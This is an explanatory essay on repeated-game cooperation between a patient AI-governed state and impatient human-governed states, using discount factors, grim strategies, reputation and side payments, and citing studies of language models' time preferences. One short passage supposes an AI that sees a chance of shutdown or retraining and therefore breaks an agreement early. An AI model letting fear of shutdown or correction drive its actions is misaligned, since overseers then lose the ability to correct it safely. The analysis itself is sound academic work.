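# Repeated cooperation between patient AI-governed states and impatient human-governed states

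## What is the problem, and why might AI-governed states be the patient ones?

States that agree to restrain themselves usually have no common ruler to enforce the agreement. Two governments may agree to limit an arsenal, a fishing fleet or a line of research, and each can then gain by exceeding the limit while the other keeps to it. Many such agreements hold because a state that cheats this year can expect less cooperation next year. This deters a state only if it cares about next year, and states may differ greatly in how much they care.

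The difference in patience could become extreme if AI systems came to run some states while people still ran others. An AI-governed state, meaning a political unit in which AI systems make the lasting decisions, might value a benefit a century away almost as much as one today. A human-governed state, where people make those decisions, might give the distant benefit hardly any weight. The problem is whether two such states could keep restraining themselves for long, and which of them would have to make concessions for that restraint to last.

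No AI-governed state exists, and very little research deals with one directly. The useful theory comes mostly from economics, where the players are people, firms or countries, but the mathematics is the same for any kind of player.

### Two states and a temptation

In this example, two states have agreed to cap the missiles each keeps near their shared border. A round is the time between one decision and the next chance to react to it. In each round, each state either keeps to the cap (restraint) or exceeds it for an immediate advantage (defection). Payoffs are in arbitrary units of whatever the decision-makers care about.

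| | The other state restrains | The other state defects |
|---|---|---|
| A state that restrains gets | 3 | 0 |
| A state that defects gets | 5 | 1 |

If both sides show restraint, each gets a payoff of 3, which game theorists call R. If both defect, each gets 1, called P. If only one defects, the defector gets 5, called T for temptation, and the other side gets 0.

Played once, this game is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a state 5 instead of 3 if the other state shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other state defects. Each state therefore does better by defecting, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. A payoff of 1 is also each state's security level, the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The other state can't push it below that level by punishing it, and it has no reason to accept an arrangement worth less to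 it.

In a repeated game, the same parties face the same situation round after round and can react to what happened before. How much a state values future benefits depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of benefit received one round later. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means more patience. Discounting compounds, so a unit two rounds away is worth δ² and a unit ten rounds away is worth δ¹⁰. If the AI-governed state has δ = 0.95, a unit ten rounds away is still worth 0.60 to it. The same unit is worth 0.03 to a mildly impatient human-governed state with δ = 0.7, and about 0.0001 to a severely impatient one with δ = 0.4.

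Suppose both states follow a rule that game theorists call "grim": restraint until the first breach, never again after it. A state that is thinking of breaking the cap compares two streams of payoffs. If it goes on restraining, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it defects, it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

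Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns that condition into 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. With letters in place of the numbers, it reads

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the defector gains in the round of the breach. The bottom is that gain plus what the defector loses in each later round.

| | δ | Value of restraining for ever | Value of defecting now |
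|---|---|---|---|
| AI-governed state | 0.95 | 60 | 24 |
| Human-governed state, mild case | 0.7 | 10 | 7.3 |
| Human-governed state, severe case | 0.4 | 5 | 5.7 |

In the mild case both states clear the threshold, and the cap is a self-enforcing agreement: each party prefers to keep it at every point because of what would follow a breach. "At every point" includes the time after a breach has happened. A threat to defect for ever would be empty if the state that made it would rather go back to restraint when the moment came. Here it would not, because against a partner that defects, restraint brings 0 and defection 1. (The technical name for an arrangement that passes this test is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.)

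In the severe case, the human-governed state gains by breaking the cap in the first round, however patient its partner is. If the grim strategy cannot keep a state to equal restraint, no other punishment can, because grim already holds a state that breaks the cap at its security level permanently.

The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen for this example. If the temptation payoff were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would be 6/8, or 0.75, and even the mild human-governed state would break the cap.

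### What goes into a discount factor

A government can have a discount factor as low as δ = 0.4 without being foolish, because the factor reflects both a preference for having things early and the chance that the decision-maker will still be there to collect. If a government cares about the next round as much as this one, but has a 30 per cent chance of losing office in between and no interest in what its successors get, it will act as if δ were 0.7. If its chance of losing office rises to 60 per cent, it will act as if δ were 0.4, even though its tastes haven't changed.

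The length of a round also matters. If a state's discount factor is 0.7 per year but its partner needs two years to notice a breach and respond, the discount factor per round is 0.7², or 0.49. This is just below the threshold, so restraint fails. If the state's discount factor were 0.95 per year, its partner could take thirteen years to respond and the threat would still work. So when an experiment reports patience as a yearly interest rate, we also need to know how long a round lasts to tell whether restraint would hold.

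### Reasons to expect patience from an AI-governed state

People in government have reasons to hurry. Politicians face elections every few years, ministers often leave their posts sooner, and everyone involved will be dead within decades. Software has no natural lifespan, and its operators can copy it, keep backups in several places and restart it after an accident. If an AI system accepted a loss today for a gain in 2200, that system or an exact copy could still be running to receive it.

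The system would also have to still have the same goals by then, in addition to surviving. In *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), a study of how permanent institutions might become, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that its goals could last that long. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any given person.

An institution's values are information, and digital error correction can preserve information almost perfectly for as long as anyone maintains the copies. Later readers of a written constitution have to argue over what it meant, but an institution with AGI could store an entire mind and ask it to judge each new case. AI systems could also do all of the institution's work, replacing human staff who have their own ambitions.

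The weak point is that a system's values may drift as it learns about a changing world, particularly if they turn out to be spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. The Forethought paper suggests several remedies. For a high-stakes decision, an institution could start a fresh copy of the system with its original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies in different ways and take a majority vote. It could frequently return routine workers to a tested state. At the extreme, it could forbid any reasoning that might lead to drift, including philosophy. With such measures, according to the paper, an institution could pursue its goals competently for millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

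If that is right, an AI-governed state could expect to be the same player, with the same payoffs, a thousand rounds from now. The risk of losing office, which lowers a human government's discount factor, would largely disappear.

The argument concerns only what is feasible, and it comes with the explicit caveat that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems the goals their designers intend. The figure of millions of years also applies to an institution that has uncontested military and economic dominance, or one that most of the world's powers have agreed to set up and arm. Two states that need each other's restraint are in a different position, because each can still seriously harm the other. Preserved values also need not be patient ones. The method would work for a wide variety of goals, so a system could in principle preserve a goal of maximizing short-term results for a million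 years.

### Reasons to doubt it

An AI system that expects to lose control has the same reason to hurry as a minister who expects to lose an election. Suppose it gives the next round a weight of 0.95 but sees a 48 per cent chance that someone will shut it down first. If it cares nothing for what happens after a shutdown, its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.52, or just over 0.49, and in the missile example it will break the cap. Shutdown would barely matter to the system if it expected a successor with the same goals, but the later rounds may be worthless to it if it expects people to retrain the successor to want something else.

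Companies build today's AI systems to serve users, and an AI government built to serve living citizens might well adopt their impatience along with their other preferences, unless its designers decided otherwise. Economic theory does not settle whether such a government would be patient. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) treats a patient superintelligence and one with no long-term stake in humanity as separate cases.

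However, human institutions are sometimes less short-sighted than the people who run them. Norway puts oil revenue into a fund meant to benefit later generations as well. Universities and churches have managed property for centuries, and foreign ministries maintain treaties through many changes of government. Politicians may also care about their party's chances of returning to office, or about their grandchildren. A human-governed state can therefore have a higher discount factor than its leaders' time in office alone would imply.

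The AI-governed state could instead be the impatient one, for example if its government were newly installed, feared being switched off, and faced an old republic with a settled foreign policy. The same calculations would then apply with the roles reversed.

### What language models choose when they can have more money later

Researchers have some evidence about how patient current AI systems are, nearly all of it from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have mostly used the standard test from psychology and economics, a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later.

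The most orderly results come from Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models to choose, on behalf of a user, between $100 at once and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They raised the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and reversed the order of the options in half of the repetitions. They then fitted a yearly interest rate to each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a round lasts one year, these two rates give discount factors of roughly 0.96 and 0.9, close to the 0.95 in the missile example. If a round lasts five years, the factors fall to about 0.83 and a little under 0.6.

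The choices were also fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with a single interest rate, every model but one scored at least 0.80, and newer models tended to score higher. Changing the user's name, which Fish and colleagues did 36 times with six of the models, made almost no difference. (The exception, Gemini 1.5 Pro, missed a further part of the study because it had gone out of service by then, a small illustration of how briefly AI systems now hold their posts.)

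These numbers look like market interest rates, and perhaps they only reflect those rates. A model trained on a lot of writing about personal finance can compare the offer with what savings or shares would earn and advise the user on that basis. This is sensible advice, but it reveals little about what the model would give up for the future if the stakes were its own. Fish and colleagues regard their scores mainly as a way of ranking models, and leave open how far the interest rates carry over to other settings.

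Language models can look much more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a 27-question survey that psychologists had earlier given to heroin users and a comparison group. The survey assumes that a sum A after a delay of D days is worth A/(1 + kD), so a larger k means less patience. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, at which a reward loses half its value after 77 days. Four models (two small Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, one Gemini and one Claude) had a k between 0.0016 and 0.0025, at which a reward takes at least 400 days to lose half its value.

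The researchers then adjusted the later sum on each question to find the point where the two Qwen models switched their answers. Much of the patience disappeared. When the smaller model had to write out its reasoning, it chose $31 immediately over $620 in a week. It had cited inflation at a lower offer on the same question. On 17 of the 27 questions, the researchers found no switching point, even with later sums up to twenty times the immediate one. In another trial, with the model playing a heroin patient, one extra dollar reversed the choice while the written reasoning stayed almost the same.

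Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, found that every model they tested discounted the future more steeply than people do, the reverse of the later survey result. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices between sooner and later sums did not fit any regular pattern of discounting, including those of several models that reason before they answer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models $1,000 now against various sums up to five years away, and found that GPT-4o discounted in a regular way, but along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to. On such a curve, value drops steeply over the first delays and slowly after that. A single δ cannot describe such a chooser. It may sincerely plan to restrain itself in every future round and still give in to temptation in the present one, which is when any decision to breach is made.

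Some of the disorder comes from weak models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. One small Qwen model picked the impossible option about half the time, mostly by taking whichever came first on the list. The leading commercial models, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, so some AI systems can reason steadily about time. But this test measures competence, and a competent system can have any discount factor.

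The discount factor also changes with instructions. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices over tiny sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and assigned them different roles. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded strongly when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Their shifts came close to the largest the test could measure, from a discount factor of 0.62 to one of 0.95. Both favoured the future when told to act as an AI or a finance minister, and the present when told to imagine living through a national disaster. Most of the other models hardly reacted to the instruction about time, and GPT-4o tended to shift in the opposite direction to the one instructed. The finance minister result suggests that an AI governing a state might be patient,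 but the disaster result suggests that it might become less so in a crisis, when agreements between states come under most strain.

Researchers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, compared a Qwen model's internal activity on short-term and long-term answers and extracted the difference as a direction. They then added or subtracted that direction while the model advised on choices between money now and money later. Without this intervention, the later sum had to be on average 2.7 times as large before the model would recommend waiting, over delays from an hour to ten years. A strong push towards the long term lowered this ratio to 1.1, and an equal push the other way raised it to 8.3. At a delay of ten years, the reward required under the short-term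 push was more than 56 times that required under the long-term push. These were large interventions, and the direction may represent more than time, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract. Pushes of the same size in a random direction had smaller effects with no consistent pattern.

Ordinary training may be enough to do something similar. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model to a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the target. They worked on risk, not time, but if patience works the same way, an AI-governed state's builders could set its discount factor and its later controllers could reset it, which no one can do to an electorate. A partner state that relied on δ = 0.95 would therefore also be relying on nobody changing it.

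These tests of patience are also all single questions with no opponent, whereas the missile cap is a repeated dilemma. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) compared models' behaviour in the two settings. They gave three models 15 choice tests of their concern for other people and for the environment, then had them play social dilemmas of up to five rounds against a scripted partner. The models weighed the other party's money about equally with their own in the tests but gave it almost no weight in the games. They did not compare patience across the two settings, but there is no obvious reason why answers about delayed dollars should carry over to repeated games better than answers about generosity.

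In that study, a description of a model's behaviour fitted to one game did help to predict its choices in the others. Watching a system play repeated games is therefore probably a better way to learn its discount factor than asking it about money. Even that would measure only one model over a handful of rounds, with tokens at stake. No AI system has yet governed a territory for decades, so δ = 0.95 is an assumption.

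## Can restraint hold when one side cares little about the future?

Suppose that an AI-governed state does have a discount factor of 0.95 and that its human-governed neighbour has one of 0.4. Each state decides for itself whether to break the cap and counts only its own gains and losses, so the first state's extra patience does not make up for its neighbour's impatience. The neighbour's factor is below the threshold of one half in the missile example, even though the two factors average 0.675. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) gives the general rule for two players who know each other's discount factors: the grim strategy is an equilibrium if and only if each player's factor reaches that player's own threshold.

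### What the threat of punishment is worth

Under the grim strategy, a state that breaks the cap gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Discounted, the later losses add up to

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P).

| | δ | Immediate gain from a breach | Loss from permanent punishment | Part of the loss that falls in the first round of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
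| AI-governed state | 0.95 | 2 | 38 | 5% |
| Human-governed state, mild case | 0.7 | 2 | 4.67 | 30% |
| Human-governed state, severe case | 0.4 | 2 | 1.33 | 60% |

The severely impatient state breaks the cap because it gains 2 by doing so and values the loss from punishment at only 1.33. The first round of punishment accounts for 0.8 of that loss, the second for 0.32 and the third for 0.13, while all later rounds together add less than 0.09. A threat to punish for a thousand rounds is therefore hardly stronger than a threat to punish for three, and the patient state's ability to keep up a punishment for centuries is of little use against such a neighbour.

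The AI-governed state has no reason to restrain itself alone, so both states exceed the cap and each gets 1 per round. The AI-governed state values permanent restraint at 60 and permanent defection at 20, while its neighbour values them at 5 and 1.67. Because the AI-governed state loses far more by its own reckoning, it has good reason to look for other terms, such as a side payment or a cap that leaves less to gain from a breach. If the immediate gain from a breach fell from 2 to 1.3, even the severely impatient state would keep to the cap.

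### How soon the other side responds

Because the first round of punishment matters so much, the speed of the response can determine whether restraint holds. The detection lag, which is the time between a breach and the other side's response, sets the length of a round.

If 0.4 is the neighbour's yearly discount factor, and the AI-governed state checks the neighbour's missiles every quarter and responds by the next quarter, the neighbour's discount factor per round is 0.4^(1/4), or about 0.80, well above one half. The neighbour is no more patient than before, but its government discounts the punishment less because it comes sooner. For example, a government with a 60 per cent chance of losing office within a year has only about a 20 per cent chance of losing it within a quarter.

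Restraint holds if the lag is no longer than the time it takes a state's discount factor to fall to the threshold. The table gives this maximum lag for the usual missile payoffs, and for a temptation payoff of 9 with a threshold of 0.75.

| Yearly discount factor | Longest lag, threshold 0.5 | Longest lag, threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.7 | 23 months | 10 months |
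| 0.4 | 9 months | just under 4 months |

These figures assume that the gains from cheating build up evenly over time, so a state caught after three months has had only a quarter of a year's gain. Extra missiles might fit this assumption if their value lay in the pressure they exert while deployed. A surprise attack or the theft of a technology would not, because a single quick breach yields the whole gain at once.

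If the severely impatient state could take the whole gain of 2 on the first day, it would cheat under quarterly checks, because its later losses would be worth only 1.94. Monthly checks would raise the loss to 2.10, just enough to deter it. Even an instant response could not raise the loss above about 2.18, so if the only penalty were the end of mutual restraint, faster detection could not deter the state from cheating for a larger immediate gain. The corresponding limit for the AI-governed state is 39.

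### When one side ignores the future completely

A player with a discount factor of zero gives no weight to later punishment. Economists usually model this case as one long-lived player facing an endless series of opponents, each of whom plays one round and knows what happened before. The opponents could be governments that each hold office for one round. Manea's *Reputation* uses the same model for a single very impatient player.

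Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, showed that the outcome depends on who moves first. If both sides choose at the same time, as in the missile example, or if the short-run player moves second, the short-run player cheats in every round, and so the long-run player does too. But if the short-run player moves first and the long-run player can answer within the same round, both can cooperate indefinitely.

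The missile payoffs show why. Suppose the human-governed state must announce and carry out its deployments first, and the AI-governed state sees them before making its own. If the human-governed state restrains itself, it gets 3. If it cheats, the AI-governed state responds in the same round and both get 1. Restraint is therefore better for the human-governed state within the round, even with a discount factor of zero. The AI-governed state could still take advantage of a neighbour that has already committed itself, but at δ = 0.95 it values later rounds too much to do so. This arrangement removes the detection lag and exposes the side that would otherwise cheat. An impatient government might well refuse to go first if it doubted its neighbour's patience.

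In general, if the long-run player is patient enough, almost any outcome that gives it more than its security level can last, provided that the short-run player is always doing what is best for itself at that moment. This limit on the short-run player's choices can raise the long-run player's security level, because the short-run player won't carry out a punishment that leaves it worse off now. A government that ignores the future will never make a sacrifice for the agreement, so the agreement has to make restraint that government's best choice within each round.

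Fudenberg and colleagues also found a drawback to policies that depend on being unpredictable, such as inspecting sites at random. In one of their examples, a long-run player would average 3 per round by tossing a fair coin to choose between an action that earns it 4 and one that earns it 2. Its opponents see the action but not the coin toss, so the player is tempted to choose the higher-earning action every time. To remove the temptation, the opponents' later play has to offset any extra gain, which limits the player's average to at most 2 for any discount factor below 1. The loss disappears if opponents can check the coin toss afterwards. A patient state that relied on random inspections would therefore benefit from letting its neighbour verify the random draw.

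### What a reputation can add

A patient state may hope that its record will persuade neighbours to take its threats and promises seriously. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied the value of such a reputation against short-run opponents. The Stackelberg action is the fixed action to which the patient player would most like to commit publicly. If opponents start with even a slight suspicion that the player is a type that always takes this action, a player with a discount factor close to 1 gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would by publicly committing to the action.

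The proof limits how many times the player can surprise opponents. Suppose opponents begin by giving a 1 per cent chance to the committed type, and the player takes the Stackelberg action in every round. Each time they see the action after thinking it less likely than not, the probability they give to the committed type at least doubles. Since a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, this can happen at most six times. If they had started at one in a million, it could happen at most 19 times. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, points out that opponents will choose their best response to the action as long as they expect it, even if they never become convinced that the player is the committed type.

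The player has to be patient because it may do badly in those rounds of surprise. The first six rounds make up 26 per cent of the game's total value at δ = 0.95, but 6 per cent at δ = 0.99.

A reputation of this kind works well to deter attacks. In the standard example, an established firm faces a series of possible competitors. Each would profit from entering the market if the firm gave way but lose money if the firm fought, so a firm known to fight keeps them out. Similarly, an AI-governed state with a record of resisting every border incursion could deter even a government that cared only about the current year, because the harm from resistance would come within that year.

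The same theorem does not help the AI-governed state in the missile example, because a neighbour that ignores the future does better by exceeding the cap, whatever fixed action the state is known for. The state's best fixed action is then to exceed the cap too, which gives it a payoff of 1, and it can already guarantee itself that much. The theorem also needs adjusting when the two sides move in turn, because some differences between strategies may never be observed. If no neighbour ever attacks, for example, nobody finds out whether the state would have resisted.

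The patient side does better if its neighbour cares somewhat about later rounds. In *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996) studied a very patient player facing a less patient one, where both play forever. In this setting, a conditional policy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, is a better reputation to have than constant defection. They proved that the patient player can get nearly as much as it could by publicly committing to the best such policy, provided the other side thinks every policy of this kind is at least possible.

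In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round, a patient player can use its reputation to get almost 1.5 per round if the less patient player is still fairly patient. The patient player could get this by cooperating only every other round while its opponent always cooperates. Reputation can therefore win the patient side better terms as well as keep an agreement going.

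The result depends on the states sometimes misreading each other's actions. If both sides see every action perfectly, a neighbour that has never broken the cap has never seen what would follow a breach, and one that has always broken it has never seen how the patient state would treat good behaviour. It might fear, as in an example Wolitzky gives, that the patient state will switch to punishing it as soon as it starts to cooperate. When signals are noisy enough that any of them can appear whatever the other side does, false alarms and missed breaches occasionally trigger every part of the patient state's policy, so the neighbour learns how that state responds. With very little noise this learning is slow, and the patient state's discount factor has to be even closer to 1.

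Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004, in a result that Wolitzky sets out, that a reputation eventually wears away when opponents observe behaviour imperfectly. Once opponents expect good behaviour so firmly that one bad signal would hardly change their minds, the player gains by cheating now and then, and these lapses gradually erode the reputation. A reputation can last if there is a small, constant chance that a new player of unknown type replaces the current one, because the player must then keep showing opponents what type it is. The possibility that people might retrain an AI government makes its patience less certain, but it could also give the government a reason to keep showing that it is patient.

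A good reputation cannot sustain equal restraint in the severe case, because it makes a threat more believable without making it larger. A neighbour with δ = 0.4 that fully believes punishment would be permanent still values the resulting loss at only 1.33.

### When neither side knows how patient the other is

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that both discount factors are known. A real government might not know its own chances of staying in office, and outsiders would know less. Maor asked when the grim strategy remains an equilibrium if each player knows its own discount factor but has only beliefs about the other's.

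A state that tries restraint with an unknown neighbour risks getting 0 instead of 1 in the first round if the neighbour defects. If the neighbour is following the grim strategy, the state gains the difference between lasting restraint and a breach, which is 36 for the AI-governed state and 2.7 for the mildly impatient human-governed state. Because it is more patient, the AI-governed state should therefore try restraint if it sees even a 3 per cent chance that the neighbour will do the same, while the human-governed state needs a 27 per cent chance.

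The neighbour weighs the same risk and must ask what the first state expects of it, and so on. Maor proved that two conditions for each player are enough, however long this chain of expectations runs. First, the player restrains itself only if its discount factor reaches its own threshold. Second, it must think the other side's restraint likely enough whenever it follows the grim strategy, and unlikely enough whenever it does not.

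Mutual doubt can still raise the threshold. Suppose each state thinks that the other's discount factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With the missile payoffs, no state below 0.5 restrains itself, so each sees at most a 50 per cent chance of meeting restraint. At those odds, restraint pays only for states at 0.6 or above. The chance of meeting one of these is 40 per cent, which rules out states below about 0.64. The steps get smaller and settle at two thirds. (In Maor's own example, with a smaller temptation, the threshold rises from one third to one half.)

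The mildly impatient state, with a discount factor of 0.7, still meets the condition for keeping to the cap. A state at 0.6 would keep to the cap if it knew its neighbour was patient and the neighbour knew its discount factor, but would break it with a neighbour it knew nothing about. States close to the threshold would therefore gain most from credible information about each other's patience.

Sometimes it is enough to know that both sides are patient, but not exactly how patient. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for strategies that remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. Such a strategy also suits a state whose factions differ in patience, provided they are all patient enough to approve of it.

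The results depend on how well the parties can observe each other. If each sees exactly what the other does, a wide range of cooperative outcomes survives. If both see the same noisy evidence, fewer survive. If each relies on its own private evidence, and their errors are unrelated, only permanent defection survives in the prisoner's dilemma. Here a player cannot tell whether its partner is about to punish or reward it, so cooperation requires players to be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The payoffs that make them indifferent depend on the exact discount factor.

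Two states that watched each other only through secret intelligence could therefore fail to keep to the cap, even if both were known to be very patient. A shared inspection system with published findings would give them a better chance.

### Does a longer future make people cooperate more?

Experimenters can't easily change how much someone cares about the future, so they vary the chance that the game will continue. After each round, a random draw either ends the game or continues it, and the players know the odds. In theory, the probability of continuing works like a discount factor, just as a government's chance of staying in office does.

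Dal Bó's 2005 paper *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that people cooperated 9 per cent of the time in games played once and 38 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was three quarters. He also compared two games with different payoffs, both with a continuation chance of one half. That chance was above the threshold for restraint in the first game (0.45) and below it in the second (0.54). Both players cooperated in almost 19 per cent of rounds in the first game and in less than 3 per cent in the second. People also cooperated more in games with a random end than in games of the same expected length with a known last round, so length alone did not explain the effect.

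Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the choices of 2,415 people from 15 papers. They found that people cooperate more when a game is more likely to continue, and that this effect grows with experience. They estimated that as the chance of continuation rises from about 0.1 to 0.9, cooperation in the opening round rises from 49 to 62 per cent in a person's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by the fifteenth.

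But passing the theoretical threshold did not guarantee cooperation. By the seventh game, people cooperated in the opening round 49 per cent of the time when restraint could be an equilibrium and 14 per cent when it could not. Cooperation depended heavily on what a player stood to lose if the other side defected. A stricter test is whether a player would still do better with restraint if the other side were equally likely to follow the grim strategy or always defect. With the missile payoffs, this raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. Cooperation was more common in games that passed the stricter test, though it was still low in some of them.

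In all these experiments, both players faced the same chance that the game would continue. The results support the idea that a longer shared future encourages restraint, but the experiments didn't test a patient player against an impatient one.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, come closer by isolating one side's decision. Their subjects played against a computer that they knew followed the grim strategy, so they didn't have to guess what the other player would do. As in the missile example, the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile only if the chance of another round was at least 0.5. Among students in the laboratory, the rate of cooperation in the first round rose from 10 per cent when that chance was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. People responded in the right direction, but only 1 to 3 per cent of subjects in each of three groups made the best choice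 every time.

On average, people cooperated more in opening rounds than they should have according to the theory, so an impatient government might sometimes show restraint even when, by strict calculation, it should not. But many people also started by cooperating and then defected when they guessed the game was about to end, although the chance of another round had not changed. This became more common with experience. A human-governed state might likewise abandon a sound agreement because its leaders wrongly believed it was close to collapse.

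Evidence on AI systems is much thinner. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance that a game would end after each round. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic competed alongside fixed strategies such as grim and tit-for-tat. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, even when this badly hurt their results. If AI governments differed as much, a neighbouring state would need to know which system it was dealing with, as well as how long the relationship was likely to last.

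## What can the two sides gain by trading early benefits for later ones?

A difference in patience weakens the threat of punishment, but it also gives the two states a reason to trade early benefits for later ones. The impatient state cares mostly about the next few rounds, while the patient state cares mostly about the rounds after those. Both can therefore gain from what economists call intertemporal trade, in which the impatient state takes more than an equal share at first and the patient state takes more later.

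Suppose that the two states share a strait and only one of them can collect the tolls in any given round. The tolls are worth 1 per round. To compare schedules, economists use a state's average payoff,

(1 − δ)(g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …),

where g₀ is what the state gets in the first round, g₁ what it gets in the second, and so on. This is the steady amount per round that the state would value as highly as the actual stream. If the states toss a coin for the tolls every round, each averages 0.5. Weighting the coin changes the shares, but the two averages still add up to 1.

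Suppose the mildly impatient human-governed state (δ = 0.7) collects the tolls for the first six rounds, and the AI-governed state (δ = 0.95) collects them in every later round. Those six rounds make up 88 per cent of the total value for the human-governed state but only 26 per cent for the AI-governed one. Their average payoffs are 0.88 and 0.74, for a total of 1.62. If both had a discount factor of 0.7, the same schedule would give them 0.88 and 0.12, and the total would again be 1.

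Two players who discount the future equally can reach only the average payoffs that some lottery over the outcomes of a single round would give them. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, proved that two players with different discount factors can usually reach others as well, including some that are better for both. Chen and Fujishige (2013), in *On the feasible payoff set of two‐player repeated games with unequal discounting*, showed that in nearly all such games the range of reachable payoffs grows as the game gets longer.

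Two human-governed states could make similar trades even if they were equally patient. In *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, Kim and Morooka (2024) studied players who live for a limited time and retire at different dates. Suppose each government serves two terms, one state's government is always in its first term while the other's is in its second, and a benefit one term later is worth half as much. If the newer government always takes the tolls, each government averages 0.67 over its time in office instead of 0.5. This gain shrinks as the governments become more patient. In *Repeated Games with Endogenous Discounting*, Kochov and Song (2020) found that identical players may also gain from trading over time if what they get in one period affects how they value benefits in another.

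### An advance and its repayment

In the missile example, the states can trade over time through side payments. The AI-governed state pays an advance in the first round, and the human-governed state pays back a smaller amount, c, in every later round. Both keep to the cap throughout. The payments could be money, technology or anything else worth about the same to both sides.

The human-governed state gets 3 − c in each round of repayment, so keeping the bargain is worth (3 − c)/0.3 to it. A breach is still worth 7.33 to it and also ends the repayments. It therefore prefers to keep the bargain as long as c is no more than 0.8.

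A stream of repayments that starts next round is worth c × δ/(1 − δ) today. The two states put very different values on it:

| Repayment per round | Cost today to the human-governed state | Value today to the AI-governed state | What the human-governed state would lose by cheating once repayment has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 7.6 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.40 | 11.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.87 | 15.2 | 0 |
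| 1.0 | 2.33 | 19.0 | it would gain 0.67 |

With a repayment of 0.8, any advance between 1.87 and 15.2 makes both states better off than equal restraint would. For example, an advance of 8 leaves the human-governed state 6.13 better off and the AI-governed state 7.2 better off, as each state values the exchange.

The bargain amounts to a loan on which the human-governed state owes interest every round but never repays the principal. At an advance of 15.2, the interest rate is 5.3 per cent per round, the lowest the AI-governed state would accept. At an advance of 1.87, the rate is 43 per cent, the highest the human-governed state would accept. Because the two states differ in patience, a wide range of rates between these limits suits both.

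A cautious lender would not ask for the full 0.8, because the human-governed state, which already has the advance, would then gain nothing by continuing to repay. A repayment of 0.6 gives it a reason to continue and still justifies an advance of up to 11.4. The lender also needs to know the human-governed state's discount factor fairly well. If the true figure is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the most that state will repay falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

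The severely impatient state (δ = 0.4) cannot borrow this way. It would break the cap even if it owed nothing, and having to repay would give it more reason to cheat.

An advance of 15.2 might also be more than the AI-governed state has to hand over at once, since it is worth about five rounds of mutual restraint. The state could spread the advance over several rounds, but its neighbour would value the later instalments less.

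If both governments could borrow and lend as much as they liked on the financial markets at the same interest rate, they would have no reason to trade early benefits for later ones with each other. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019), in *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, report Lehrer and Pauzner's answer that borrowers with different finances may face different interest rates. States also bargain over things that no market sells, such as where each may station its missiles.

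### Why some of these bargains cannot last

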